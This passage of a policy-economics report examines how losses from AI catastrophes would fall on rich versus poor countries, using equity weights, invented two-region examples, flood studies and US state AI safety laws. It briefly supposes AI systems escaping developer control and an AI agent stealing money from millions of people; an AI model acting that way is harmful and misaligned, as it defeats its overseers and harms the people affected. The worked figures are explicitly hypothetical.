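Some argue that AI would make wars worse in poorer countries because that is where many wars already happen. Abungu and colleagues note that Africa, Asia and the Middle East have had the most armed conflicts involving states over the past 40 years, with about 31 in Africa in 2020. Autonomous weapons could let small groups carry out large attacks, and leaders might start wars more readily if fewer of their own soldiers would die.

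Abungu and colleagues argue that armed groups in poor countries could get advanced AI weapons from others, in response to sceptics who say these groups lack the expertise and computing power to use them. Foreign governments have allegedly supplied drones to both sides in Sudan's civil war, and armed groups also adapt commercial products and buy from smugglers. AI weapons may also become cheaper, as drones did.

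This answer is convincing about access, but it doesn't show that most victims of AI-enabled war would live in poor countries. That depends on which war happens. AI weapons in existing civil wars would mainly kill poor people, whereas a war between the United States and China over AI would kill many people in rich and middle-income countries and could cut off food and fuel to everyone else. A modeller would do better to treat these as separate scenarios than to average them.

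The AI boom could contribute to conflict even without AI weapons. Rethink Priorities describes how unregulated rare earth mining grew in Myanmar after the 2021 coup to meet demand from Chinese semiconductor makers. Money from the mining passed through ethnic militias and helped finance the military government.

Most of the harm from repression never appears as a monetary loss. Rethink Priorities argues that AI makes it cheaper for rulers to watch and silence critics, so they have less reason to win support by providing schools or hospitals. If machines also do more of the work, rulers depend less on citizens' labour, and citizens lose some of the bargaining power that helped earlier generations win better government. Abungu and colleagues think poorer countries are especially at risk because many have weak courts, underfunded civil society groups and poorly enforced privacy laws. They cite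 reports that governments in Uganda and Zimbabwe already use AI to monitor journalists and activists.

Weak institutions would make abuse harder to stop, but running a surveillance state also takes some capacity. A government without a reliable register of its citizens may struggle to track them with AI, while a richer, more digital state has far more data to search. Cheap imported systems could remove this obstacle. For now, the people at greatest risk may live in middle-income countries whose governments have good technology and few constraints on how they use it.

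Abungu and colleagues also argue that people in the Global South would be easier for AI systems to manipulate, partly because surveys find more trust in AI in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa than in richer ones. This survey evidence is weaker, since people may trust AI because it has been useful to them, and a survey about trust doesn't measure whether someone would fall for a lie.

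### Whether low digital dependence protects people

The people whom most disasters hit hardest might be among the safest in some AI catastrophes. If cloud computing failed, a family that grows its own food, draws water from a well and keeps its savings in cash or livestock would hardly notice, while an office worker in Singapore could lose access to money, transport and work within hours.

But this protects fewer people than it seems to. Many poor countries import fuel, medicine, fertiliser and some of their food through ports and shipping companies that need working computers. Millions of families also depend on money sent by relatives abroad. A digital failure in rich countries could interrupt these imports and payments, even for villages without internet access.

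The protection is also shrinking. In World Bank surveys of formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, an average of about 20% had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. In Nigeria, 21% of firms that keep mainly handwritten records use AI in some form. These firms could presumably still manage without it, but that may change as more of them automate whole processes. The World Bank warns developing countries about depending too heavily on a single AI supplier.

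Low dependence on digital systems helps a country most at the start of a disaster, while good institutions matter more afterwards. To recover from a major AI incident, a country needs people who can work out what happened, engineers who can restore the systems, hospitals with spare capacity and officials who can get a quick answer from the AI company involved. Georgieva reports that advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries. This makes advanced economies more exposed to digital failures, but probably also better able to repair them.

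Poorer countries wouldn't have to develop every defence themselves. A software fix written in California can protect a bank in Lagos as soon as the bank installs it. Hospitals, electricity grids and public trust are much harder to copy. The difference in losses between countries should therefore be smaller for attacks that a software update can stop than for epidemics or long power cuts. "Poorer countries" is also too broad a category, since India has a large technology industry and could adapt in ways the Democratic Republic of the Congo could not.

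If people lost control of a powerful AI system, where the harm fell would depend on how severe the disaster was. A system that disrupted finance or electricity would probably do the most monetary damage in rich countries, much as in the Lloyd's scenario. Abungu and colleagues also consider that such a system could kill very large numbers of people or cause human extinction. They think mass deaths in the Global South would be particularly unjust, because richer countries develop the technology and get most of the benefits. Neither subsistence farming nor good hospitals would protect anyone from extinction, so about one in six victims would live in high-income countries, in line with those countries' share of the world's population.

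The table rates confidence in where the losses would fall, which is a separate matter from how likely each scenario is.

| Scenario | Likely victims | Type of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on payments | Most lost output in North America, Europe and East Asia; hardship among poor users of mobile money is unmeasured | Modelled losses by country from Lloyd's, not specific to AI | Moderate for lost output, low for hardship |
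| Worldwide epidemic | Most deaths in low-income and middle-income countries | Analogy with 1918 and COVID-19 | Fairly high for the number of deaths, low for the risk per person |
| Crash in AI investments | Shareholders and lenders first, then workers and borrowers in emerging markets | Analysis of financial links by the IMF | Moderate for the first losses, low for the later ones |
| Sudden loss of jobs | A larger share of workers in rich countries, but possibly more workers in poorer ones | Estimates of exposure and automation risk, not of harm | Low |
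| AI-enabled war | Civilians in existing war zones, unless major powers fight each other | Argument from current conflicts | Low |
| AI-enabled repression | People in countries with capable governments and weak legal limits | Argument, with some current cases | Low to moderate |
| Loss of control short of extinction | Users of digital systems first, then people who depend on imports | Conjecture | Very low |
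| Human extinction | Everyone | True by definition | Certain |

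## When weighting changes the ranking of AI scenarios

This section uses a hypothetical world with two regions, and all the numbers are invented. The rich region has a fifth of the people, an average income of $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million. The poor region has an average income of $6,000 and a VSL of $1 million. Three AI catastrophes could happen: an attack on payment systems, a pandemic that someone starts with an AI system's help, and an infrastructure failure that cuts off power and water only in the poor region.

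| | Rich region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Payments attack | $1,000 billion | $20 billion |
| Pandemic, economic loss | $100 billion | $15 billion |
| Pandemic, deaths | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| Infrastructure failure | None | $40 billion |

A person in the poor region is five times as likely to die in the pandemic as a person in the rich one, which matches the projection from the 1918 influenza. The next table gives the total loss from each catastrophe in billions of dollars. The weighted rows use each region's own VSL, with the rich region's income as the reference.

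| Method | Payments attack | Pandemic | Infrastructure failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights, each region's own VSL | 1,020 | 715 | 40 |
| No weights, average VSL of $2.8 million | 1,020 | 1,291 | 40 |
| η = 1 | 1,200 | 4,450 | 400 |
| η = 1.4 | 1,502 | 10,724 | 1,005 |

Deaths add $200 billion to the pandemic's cost in the rich region and $400 billion in the poor one, bringing the regional totals to $300 billion and $415 billion. At η = 1, the poor region's losses count ten times as much, so the pandemic's weighted total is 300 + 10 × 415, or $4,450 billion.

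The payments attack ranks first only in the top row. The infrastructure failure ranks last in every row, but at η = 1.4 its total has grown 25-fold, to two-thirds of the attack's.

### The η at which two scenarios tie

Let w be the weight on the poor region's losses. The pandemic and the payments attack tie when

1,000 + 20w = 300 + 415w

which gives w = 700/395, or about 1.77. Because incomes differ tenfold, w equals 10^η, so the break-even η is about 0.25. The infrastructure failure ties with the payments attack when 1,000 + 20w = 40w. That requires a weight of 50, and an η of about 1.70.

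The first reversal is hard to avoid. Anyone who thinks a dollar is worth even twice as much to a person with a tenth of the income will rank the pandemic above the payments attack. The German, British and former American official weights all correspond to an η of 1 or more, which is enough to produce the reversal even if the loss estimates contain large errors. The break-even η would be 0.87 if the pandemic killed 100,000 people in the poor region instead of 400,000, and 0.76 if the poor region's VSL were about $316,000, as it would be if the VSL fell faster than income.

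The infrastructure failure overtakes the payments attack only if η is above 1.70, and economists disagree about whether it is. Values inferred from British income taxes are lower, and those inferred from British demand for insurance are higher. *Risk Aversion, Inequality and Economic Evaluation of Flood Damages* (Frontuto, Dalmazzone and colleagues, 2020) lists estimates for nine Latin American countries, from 1.1 in Honduras to 1.9 in Colombia and Peru. Three of the nine are above 1.70, so an analyst who used Peru's estimate would rank the infrastructure failure above the payments attack, but one who used Argentina's would not.

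This comparison is also sensitive to the loss estimate. The break-even η would be 1.40 if the infrastructure failure cost $60 billion and 2.0 if it cost $30 billion. Few modellers could estimate the damage from an event like this to within a factor of two. A modeller who ranks these two scenarios should therefore report the break-even η with the ranking, so that readers can see how much the ranking depends on η.

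### When no weights can change the order

If the modeller leaves out deaths, the pandemic costs $100 billion in the rich region and $15 billion in the poor one, and the payments attack costs more in both. With any positive weights on the two regions, the attack's total stays higher. In general, if one scenario is worse for every group, no positive weights can reverse the order. Equity weights therefore can't correct a model that counts only economic damage and misses most of a pandemic's harm.

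With deaths included, the pandemic is worse than the infrastructure failure in both regions, so no choice of weights changes their order either. The choice of VSL can change it, because the infrastructure failure does more economic damage in the poor region. If the modeller valued a death there at less than $62,500, or about ten years' income, the infrastructure failure would be worse for that region.

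If each of two scenarios is worse for a different group, an analyst can rank either one as worse by choosing suitable positive weights. But hardly anyone who favours weighting would give rich people's dollars more weight than poor people's, so the analyst can rule that out and add up each scenario's losses from the poorest group upwards. If one scenario's running total is higher at every step, it is worse under any positive weights that don't rise with income.

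Suppose the pandemic still kills 420,000 people, but everyone faces the same risk. About 84,000 then die in the rich region and 336,000 in the poor one.

| Loss ($ billion) | Payments attack | Pandemic with equal risks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor region | 20 | 351 |
| Rich region | 1,000 | 940 |
| Both regions | 1,020 | 1,291 |

The attack is slightly worse for the rich region, but the pandemic is worse for the poor region and for both regions together. The pandemic therefore ranks as the worse scenario at η = 0 and at every higher value, so the modeller can rank the two without choosing η.

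This test is closely related to work on income inequality. A Lorenz curve shows the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10% of people, the poorest 20%, and so on. The economist Anthony Atkinson built on Hugh Dalton's principle that moving income from a richer person to an otherwise identical poorer one raises total welfare (LIS, 2017). In 1970 Atkinson proved that if one distribution's Lorenz curve lies above another's and its average income is at least as high, anyone who favours higher incomes and dislikes inequality will judge it better. As Bellù and Liberati (2005) explain in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, the result doesn't depend on the exact formula for welfare.

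Atkinson's theorem does not rank two distributions when the more equal one has the lower average, which is common after a disaster. In one of Bellù and Liberati's examples, five people have incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, and the richest loses 2. The Lorenz curve rises because the others now have larger shares, although nobody has gained. A payments attack that mainly hurt the rich could likewise make a country look better on a measure of inequality.

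In 1983 Anthony Shorrocks solved this problem by multiplying the Lorenz curve by average income. For each share of the population, counting from the poorest, the new curve shows that group's total income divided by the number of people in the whole population. In the example, taking 2 from the richest person lowers the end of the curve and leaves the rest unchanged, so the curve reflects the loss. If one distribution's curve is higher throughout, the same broad range of judges as in Atkinson's theorem prefer it. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on how much a judge dislikes inequality.

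If a disaster doesn't change who is poorer than whom, adding up losses from the poorest group upwards is the same as applying Shorrocks's test to what people have left. The test also works for large losses, because it covers every utility function in which an extra dollar helps less as income rises. It handles deaths less well, because being dead is not the same as having a low income. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) cite extensions of the Lorenz approach to several goods, by Serge-Christophe Kolm and by Atkinson and François Bourguignon. A modeller who refuses to put a price on lives would need an extension of this kind.

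### Extinction

A catastrophe that kills everyone is the worst scenario for every group, so it ranks as the most severe under any weights. If the invented world has eight billion people, the deaths alone are valued at $16 quadrillion in the rich region and $6.4 quadrillion in the poor one. An ordinary VSL is unreliable for a loss this large, but no plausible value would rank a pandemic with 420,000 deaths as worse than extinction.

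Extinction's rank by expected loss also depends on its probability. Without weights, extinction is about 31,000 times as bad as the pandemic. At η = 1 it is about 18,000 times as bad, because the pandemic's victims are more concentrated in the poor region. If the pandemic has a 1% chance each year, extinction has the larger expected loss when its yearly chance is above about 1 in 3.1 million without weights, or about 1 in 1.8 million at η = 1.

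Applying the dominance rule to each region's expected loss shows that the weights can change the ranking of extinction and the pandemic only if the yearly chance of extinction is between 1 in 5.3 million and 1 in 1.5 million. Above that range, extinction has the higher expected loss in both regions, and below it, the pandemic does. Someone who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 will therefore disagree with someone who puts it at 1 in 100 million about which matters more, whatever value of η they use.

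### Reversals in flood research

Most published examples of equity weights changing a ranking concern floods. Frontuto and colleagues studied Durán, a city in coastal Ecuador where poor people have settled on the lowest land. They combined flood maps with a survey of 213 households to estimate the yearly damage in each census sector, then multiplied the damage by equity weights. The table gives their results for floods that happen about once in five years, in the four sectors with the most damage.

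| Sector | Average household income ($) | Expected yearly damage ($) | Damage with equity weights ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4002 | 7,153 | 13,901 | 57,056 |
| 28008 | 5,943 | 12,723 | 50,473 |
| 6011 | 9,324 | 12,433 | 31,884 |
| 18002 | 5,452 | 11,502 | 76,014 |

Sector 18002 rises from fourth place to first. A government using the weighted figures to decide where to build defences would start there instead of in Sector 4002, where houses are larger and more are concrete.

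Weighting does reverse the ranking, but the result is not robust. Sector 18002's average income implies a weight of about 1.8, yet weighting multiplied its damage by 6.6. Most of the increase probably comes from a few households with very low incomes, and the sector's total covers only 12 households. For the median household, Sector 6011 comes first both before and after weighting, although it has the highest average income of the four sectors. Frontuto and colleagues also report an η of 1.5 for the weights and 1.2 for the results, which makes the calculation hard to check.

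Weighting can also greatly increase a loss total without changing the ranking. Kind, Botzen and Aerts (2020), in *Social vulnerability in cost-benefit analysis for flood risk management*, compared three wards of Ho Chi Minh City that would all suffer in a once-in-a-century flood. Their measure combines equity weights with a correction for the share of annual income each person loses. They had almost no data on insurance, aid and savings, so they tried different assumptions about them.

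| | Ward 1 | Ward 2 | Ward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income ($ a year) | 1,700 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
| Expected damage ($ thousand a year) | 109 | 328 | 191 |
| Welfare loss with no insurance, aid or savings ($ thousand a year) | 2,904 | 11,213 | 6,468 |
| Welfare loss with targeted aid ($ thousand a year) | 80 | 342 | 157 |

Without financial protection, the welfare loss is about 30 times the damage, but Ward 2 comes first and Ward 1 last in every row. Incomes in the three wards are similar, and the poorest ward already had the most damage, so weighting could only reinforce the order. Most of the 30-fold increase comes from how Kind and colleagues treated people who lost more than a year's income. They assigned each of them a loss of $150,000, a rough value of a statistical life for Vietnam, as though they would die. They call this unrealistic because governments and donors would probably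 step in.

An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *Accounting for risk aversion, income distribution and social welfare in cost-benefit analysis*, used a hypothetical flood case in which weighting did change the recommendations about what to do and whom to protect. The contrast between the two papers is a reason for caution about invented examples, including the one in this section, because an author can choose losses that produce a reversal.

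There is also evidence of reordering on a national scale. Walsh and Hallegatte's *Measuring Natural Risks in the Philippines* simulates how individual households recover from disasters. It finds that analyses based on damaged assets steer investment towards the richest regions, and that focusing on poverty or well-being changes which regions take priority. Across 132 countries, Middelanis and colleagues found no correlation between how well people cope with losses and how exposed or physically vulnerable their country is to natural hazards, so a ranking by damage is a poor substitute for a ranking by well-being.

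All these studies compare places that face natural hazards, not AI scenarios. Reversals should be more common when a model covers the whole world, because average incomes can differ 50-fold between countries. In Durán, the richest of the four sectors has less than twice the income of the poorest.

### Finer income groups and larger losses

Prest and colleagues expected finer income data to increase the effect of weighting on the cost of carbon. The effect on a ranking is harder to predict, because finer data could raise either scenario's total more than the other's. Suppose half the people in the invented world's poor region live on $2,000 and half on $10,000, which keeps the average at $6,000. The η at which the infrastructure failure overtakes the payments attack then depends on which half each disaster hits.

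| Who bears the poor region's losses | Break-even η |
|---|---|
| One group with an income of $6,000 | 1.70 |
| Both halves equally, in both disasters | 1.32 |
| The poorer half in the infrastructure failure, the better-off half in the payments attack | 0.98 |
| The better-off half in both disasters | 2.18 |

The third row is plausible, since better-off people may use digital payments more. The infrastructure failure would then rank ahead at every official value of η. Data on who depends on the power and water systems would help settle this ranking more than further argument about η.

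The same split barely affects the comparison between the pandemic and the payments attack. If the poor region's losses fall equally on both halves, the break-even η moves from 0.25 to 0.27. Even if all the region's deaths were in the poorer half, whose lower income implies a lower VSL, the break-even η would stay below 0.5.

The example has so far treated every monetary loss as small, but large losses per victim also affect the ranking. If the infrastructure failure instead cost eight million people $5,000 each, or five-sixths of a year's income, the correction for large losses would lower the break-even η from 1.70 to 1.12. If the payments attack's losses in the rich region fell on 20 million people who lost $50,000 each, the correction would raise the η at which the pandemic overtakes the attack from 0.25 to 0.42.

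The usual formula fails when victims lose more than they earn in a year. Frontuto and colleagues found that this was common in Durán's poor neighbourhoods, where a flood could do more damage to a house and its contents than the family earned. They replaced income with a rough measure of wealth, which adds a year's income to the most damage a flood could do to the family's property. This keeps the share lost below 100%, but it also makes a family that owns its house look less vulnerable, even if nobody would lend against the house after a flood.

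### Weights and uncertain probabilities

The totals so far assume that each disaster has happened. To rank scenarios by expected loss, a modeller also needs their probabilities, which are the weakest part of any AI catastrophe model. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible events into those people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has imagined. Most AI catastrophes belong to the last two groups, so there is no record of how often they happen.

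One way to compare the two problems is to use each scenario's average weight, which is its weighted total divided by its unweighted total. At η = 1, the average weight is about 1.2 for the payments attack, 6.2 for the pandemic and 10 for the infrastructure failure. Weighting therefore raises the pandemic's importance relative to the payments attack by a factor of 5.3, as would an error of that size in their relative probabilities. Such errors are easy to make. Lloyd's, for example, left it unclear whether the probabilities in its payments scenario cover one year or five.

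Suppose a modeller thinks the pandemic and the payments attack are equally likely, but knows each probability only to within a range. All values in the range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, and the two errors are independent. The table gives the chance that the pandemic has the larger expected loss.

| Range for each probability, from lowest to highest | No weights | η = 1 | η = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
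| Known exactly | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tenfold | 36% | 91% | 99% |
| Hundredfold | 43% | 74% | 84% |
| Thousandfold | 45% | 67% | 74% |

With a tenfold range, the choice of weights still matters a great deal. The modeller would lean towards ranking the payments attack higher without weights, but would be fairly confident that the pandemic ranks higher with them. With a thousandfold range, any ranking of the two is unreliable, and better evidence about their probabilities would help more than agreement on η.

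When two scenarios have similar expected losses, much less uncertainty is enough to make their ranking unclear. With a tenfold range, the infrastructure failure has a 34% chance of a larger expected loss than the payments attack at η = 1.4, and a 62% chance at η = 2. Raising η past the break-even value of 1.70 therefore hardly justifies a change of policy. By contrast, if η = 1 and the infrastructure failure were a hundred times as likely as the payments attack, it would have the larger expected loss throughout both ranges.

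Weights are useful even when the probabilities are uncertain, because a dollar still isn't worth the same to everyone. A probability estimate can be too high or too low, and a modeller may not know which, but leaving out the weights always moves the ranking towards disasters that hit rich people. Uncertain probabilities are a good reason to avoid claiming a precise order, though.

Weights and probabilities can only be applied to disasters that are on the list. Carpenter and colleagues warn of what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. The disaster stories they propose could counter this habit, but their locations also matter. Besides the nerve agent attack in New York, their main example is a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, taken from a US Treasury exercise. If nobody writes a story about a failure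 of mobile money in Nairobi, that failure has no probability or loss in the model, which has the same effect as giving its victims a weight of zero.

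## Whose losses count, and whether to publish one total or several

Before a national government chooses weights for AI losses abroad, it has to decide whether to count them. Economists call this the question of standing. Prest and colleagues list three ways for a US analysis to treat people who live elsewhere: give them no standing, a weight of zero; count their dollars the same as Americans' dollars, a weight of one; or weight their losses by income, which gives most of them a weight above one.

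For climate change, raising the weight from zero to one can increase the SCC about tenfold. Income weights at η = 1.4 increase it nearly eightfold, so the two choices together can change the estimate by a factor of about 80 without any change in the science.

US regulatory analyses usually give losses abroad a weight of zero. Bressler and Heal report that the vast majority put numbers only on domestic effects. An analysis of mercury limits described the health benefits abroad only in words. In 1996 NASA considered whether debris from the International Space Station could kill people in other countries, but didn't put a price on those deaths.

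In the invented world of the last section, suppose the rich region's government gives the poor region no standing. It would count $1,000 billion for the payments attack, $300 billion for the pandemic and nothing for the infrastructure failure.

### How a government might weight harm abroad

Anthoff and Tol (2010), in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change*, describe four positions that a national government could take. Three of them fit one formula, which appears with different symbols in the 2007 working paper of the same title by Anthoff and Tol:

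total = home losses + φ × sum of [foreign losses × (home income / foreign income)^η]

Here φ (phi) is how much the government cares about a foreigner's well-being compared with a citizen's. A sovereign government, in their terms, sets it at zero. An altruistic one chooses a value between zero and one. A "good neighbour" sets it at one, but only for harm that it causes. The fourth must compensate foreigners for the damage it does. Each dollar of that damage costs its own citizens a dollar, whatever the victims earn, so the government gives foreign losses a weight of one.

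The table shows the cost of a tonne of carbon, in 1995 dollars, from the perspective of three regions, with η = 1 and φ = 0.1 for the altruist. Dividing the figures by 3.67 gives the cost per tonne of carbon dioxide.

| Region deciding | Sovereign | Altruistic | Compensating | Good neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 13.35 | 33.76 | 125.27 |
| China | 7.49 | 8.59 | 12.70 | 18.49 |
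| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.57 | 0.92 | 18.85 | 4.02 |

For the United States, the highest figure is 138 times the lowest, but for China it is only 2.5 times. China's range is narrower because it suffers almost half of the world's damage in this model, so ignoring foreigners' losses leaves out much less. Sub-Saharan Africa would pay more as a compensator than as a good neighbour, because it would have to cover rich countries' losses in full.

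Standing would therefore matter more for some AI catastrophes than for others. The United States bears about 31% of the losses in the Lloyd's payments scenario, so giving foreigners a weight of one would roughly triple the total for American losses alone. But Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If an AI-assisted epidemic killed the same share of people everywhere, including foreigners would multiply the death count by about 24.

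The difference between an altruist and a good neighbour also matters for AI. A US government acting as either would count the losses from a disaster in Kenya caused by an American company's model, but only an altruist would count them if the model were Chinese.

Anthoff and Tol object to national governments using average world income as the reference. American income was 4.3 times the world average in their data, so at η = 1 a dollar of damage to an American would count as 23 cents. A US agency that compared damage weighted this way with unweighted costs would be undervaluing harm to its own voters. They also criticize the British government and the European Commission for weighting climate damage but not the effects of other policies. As a result, an illness in Europe counted for less if climate change caused it than if air pollution did. A government that weighted only AI losses would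 create the same inconsistency between AI-run cyberattacks and ordinary ones.

The best argument for giving foreign losses a weight of zero is that a government answers to its citizens, who pay for its safeguards. Even so, it should count foreign losses that also harm its citizens, such as an epidemic that spreads across the border or a shortage of imported medicine. A weight of zero is also much harder to defend for harm that a country's own companies cause than for misfortunes it had no part in, because ordinary morality and law both hold people responsible for damage they do to others.

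### Four users with different questions

An AI loss model could have at least four kinds of user.

| User | Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer setting reserves | How much could it owe in a very bad year? | Insured losses in ordinary dollars |
| National regulator | Is a safeguard worth its cost? | Deaths and well-being losses at home, plus losses abroad at a stated weight |
| AI developer deciding on a release | How much harm would the release add? | Change in expected deaths and losses worldwide, by group |
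| International body allocating protection | Where would the next dollar prevent the most harm? | Well-being loss prevented per dollar spent, with weights between countries |

The insurer needs plain dollars because it pays claims in them, but its figures can be a poor guide to the size of a disaster. An insurer that has sold $1 billion of cover owes at most $1 billion, whether the disaster does $2 billion of damage or $2 trillion, so very large catastrophes look alike in its accounts. Limited cover is already a practical concern for Anthropic, which disclosed in its filing to sell shares to the public that insurers may lack the capacity to cover large-scale harm from AI (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

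A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much the release would change expected losses. Suppose an epidemic that would kill a million people has a 1% chance of happening each year, and releasing the model would raise that to 1.1%. The release would add 1,000 expected deaths a year. The developer might owe little or nothing for those deaths, especially if the disaster bankrupted it, so its expected legal bill is a poor measure of the losses.

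An international body could waste money by sending it wherever losses are largest, because some losses are hard to prevent. Suppose $10 million of security equipment would prevent $50 million of expected losses in a country with an average income of $20,000, or $20 million in one with an average income of $2,000. Without equity weights, the equipment should go to the richer country. At η = 1, a dollar lost in the poorer country counts ten times as much, so the equipment should go there instead.

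The infrastructure failure in the invented world costs the poor region $40 billion. If local insurers covered 5% of that, they would owe $2 billion. A regulator in the rich region that counted only domestic losses would record zero. An international body that used η = 1 and the rich region's income as its reference would record $400 billion. Each figure could be right for its user, but an aid agency that planned around the insurers' $2 billion would miss most of the harm.

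### What the law counts as a catastrophe

Some American states have written definitions of AI catastrophe into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a risk as catastrophic if, in a single incident, a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss.

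The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also uses them and takes effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

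Legislators lowered the threshold for people but not for money. An early draft of the California bill, which the California Assembly analysed in committee, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) records that New York's original act set it at 100 or more. Both versions already had the $1 billion threshold. The laws now treat about 50 casualties as equivalent to $1 billion, or $20 million each, up from $10 million. This is not a VSL, because serious injuries count as much as deaths and the legislators probably chose round numbers.

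Fifty casualties count the same in Niger as in California. So does a dollar of property damage, although losing a dollar hurts a poorer person more. Suppose many people on the reference income each lose a little, for a total of $1 billion. Among people with a tenth of that income, small losses totaling $100 million would do as much harm at η = 1, and about $40 million would at η = 1.4.

For example, suppose an AI agent steals $300 from each of three million people who earn $6,000 a year. The total is $900 million, so the theft falls below the threshold if nobody dies or is seriously injured. Stealing $50,000 from each of 21,000 Americans would exceed the threshold, with a total of $1.05 billion. With a reference income of $60,000 and η = 1, the theft from the poorer victims is equivalent to a loss of about $9 billion.

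The laws also leave out some kinds of loss. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage, so a crash in AI investments would not qualify however much shareholders lost. The definition of property includes intangible property but doesn't mention lost wages or output. The loss in the Lloyd's scenario is measured in GDP, so a court might have to decide how much of a loss like that would count. Many small thefts in separate incidents might never add up to a catastrophe under these definitions.

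Harm abroad appears to count, because none of the three definitions limits where the victims or the property must be. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but it does not require the harm to occur there. On a plain reading, these laws give foreigners full standing with a weight of one, although a court could interpret them more narrowly.

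Regulators may still learn little about who the victims are. California's incident reports must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. They don't have to include the number of victims or their countries or incomes. New York's act lets its regulator add reporting requirements, so the regulator could ask for these details without a new law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of the state law's definitions every year, but the definition of catastrophic risk is not one of them.

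There are good reasons for a flat $1 billion threshold. It determines which risks developers must assess and disclose, and a model that could steal $100 million from poor people could probably steal $1 billion from rich ones. A fixed sum is also easy to apply before anyone knows who the victims will be. These reasons are weaker when the harm depends on local conditions, such as poorly protected mobile money services, or when a developer must decide whether to report an incident that has already happened. Legislators could keep the $1 billion figure and add a third threshold, such as 10,000 people who each lose more than a fifth of their annual income. That would protect poor victims without requiring agreement on η.

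### Counting deaths before pricing them

A modeller could avoid choosing weights by publishing each group's losses separately. Bressler and Heal recommend something similar for climate change. Because pricing deaths is controversial, they want analysts to show the number of deaths first and then explain how they converted it into money.

They take this advice from the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), a review of how the US government estimated the SCC. The National Academies wanted models to report physical effects where possible, such as deaths and changes in crop yields, because these depend on fewer assumptions and are easier to compare with other research. The three models the government used at the time expressed all damage as a share of GDP and calculated physical effects first for only some kinds of damage, such as deaths and illness in the model that Anthoff and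 Tol used.

The strongest reason to follow this advice is that readers can't recover the counts from a total. Suppose two models each estimate that an epidemic would cost $100 billion. One predicts 10,000 deaths valued at $10 million each, and the other predicts 100,000 deaths valued at $1 million each. A reader who saw only the totals wouldn't know that the predicted deaths differ by a factor of ten. If the death counts were published too, epidemiologists could check them, and readers who disagree about the value of a life could calculate their own totals.

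The next table shows results that might be published from an AI model for the pandemic in the invented world. It divides each region into a poorer and a better-off half, and the numbers are again invented.

| | Poor region, poorer half | Poor region, better-off half | Rich region, poorer half | Rich region, better-off half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average income ($) | 2,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
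| Deaths | 250,000 | 150,000 | 13,000 | 7,000 |
| Economic loss ($ billion) | 5 | 10 | 35 | 65 |
| Insured part of that loss ($ billion) | 0 | 1 | 10 | 35 |
| People who lose over a fifth of their annual income (million) | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Real estimates would also need ranges, which readers can't simply add. The poor region's worst year in a century might come from an infrastructure failure and the rich region's from a payments attack, so the sum of the two losses wouldn't be the world's worst year in a century. A modeller can solve this by also publishing the simulated losses, with a row for each event and a column for each group. Anyone could then apply their own weights to each row and draw a new exceedance probability curve.

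### When readers add up the columns

The main objection to such a table is that most readers will add the columns together anyway. A journalist who wants one number for a headline will write that the pandemic costs $115 billion, which leaves out the deaths and gives every dollar a weight of one. Weighting dollars equally amounts to using Negishi weights, which give rich people's utility more weight, so it isn't neutral. If a modeller doesn't choose weights, readers may therefore choose them without realising it.

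A regulator with a limited budget also has to rank scenarios, and the table alone may not settle the order. The modeller can help by publishing a few totals beside it, each with its weights stated. The totals below all come from the pandemic table. Unless otherwise noted, they value deaths at a VSL proportional to income, set at $10 million for an income of $60,000, which is also the reference income. They differ slightly from the totals in the last section because each region now has two income groups.

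| Total | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Insured economic losses only | 46 |
| Rich region only | 270 |
| Everyone, no weights | 618 |
| Everyone, no weights, average VSL of $2.8 million | 1,291 |
| Everyone, η = 1 | 4,523 |
| Everyone, η = 1.4 | 13,883 |

A reader who sees all six is unlikely to mistake the $618 billion for a plain fact about the pandemic. Where the order of two scenarios depends on η, the modeller could also give the break-even value. The withdrawn US guidance is a precedent for showing both kinds of total, since it let agencies present weighted results either as their main estimate or as a check on an unweighted one.

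Publishing losses by group could also backfire when most of the deaths are abroad, because a government may find them easier to ignore than if they were included in a single worldwide total. But a government can already ask its analysts to count only its own citizens, as American agencies usually have. If losses in other countries are published too, its critics can work out how many deaths it left out.

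Publishing several totals also makes it easier for officials to find one that supports what they already wanted to do. A regulator could limit this by announcing which total it will use, and why, before the modeller runs the scenarios.
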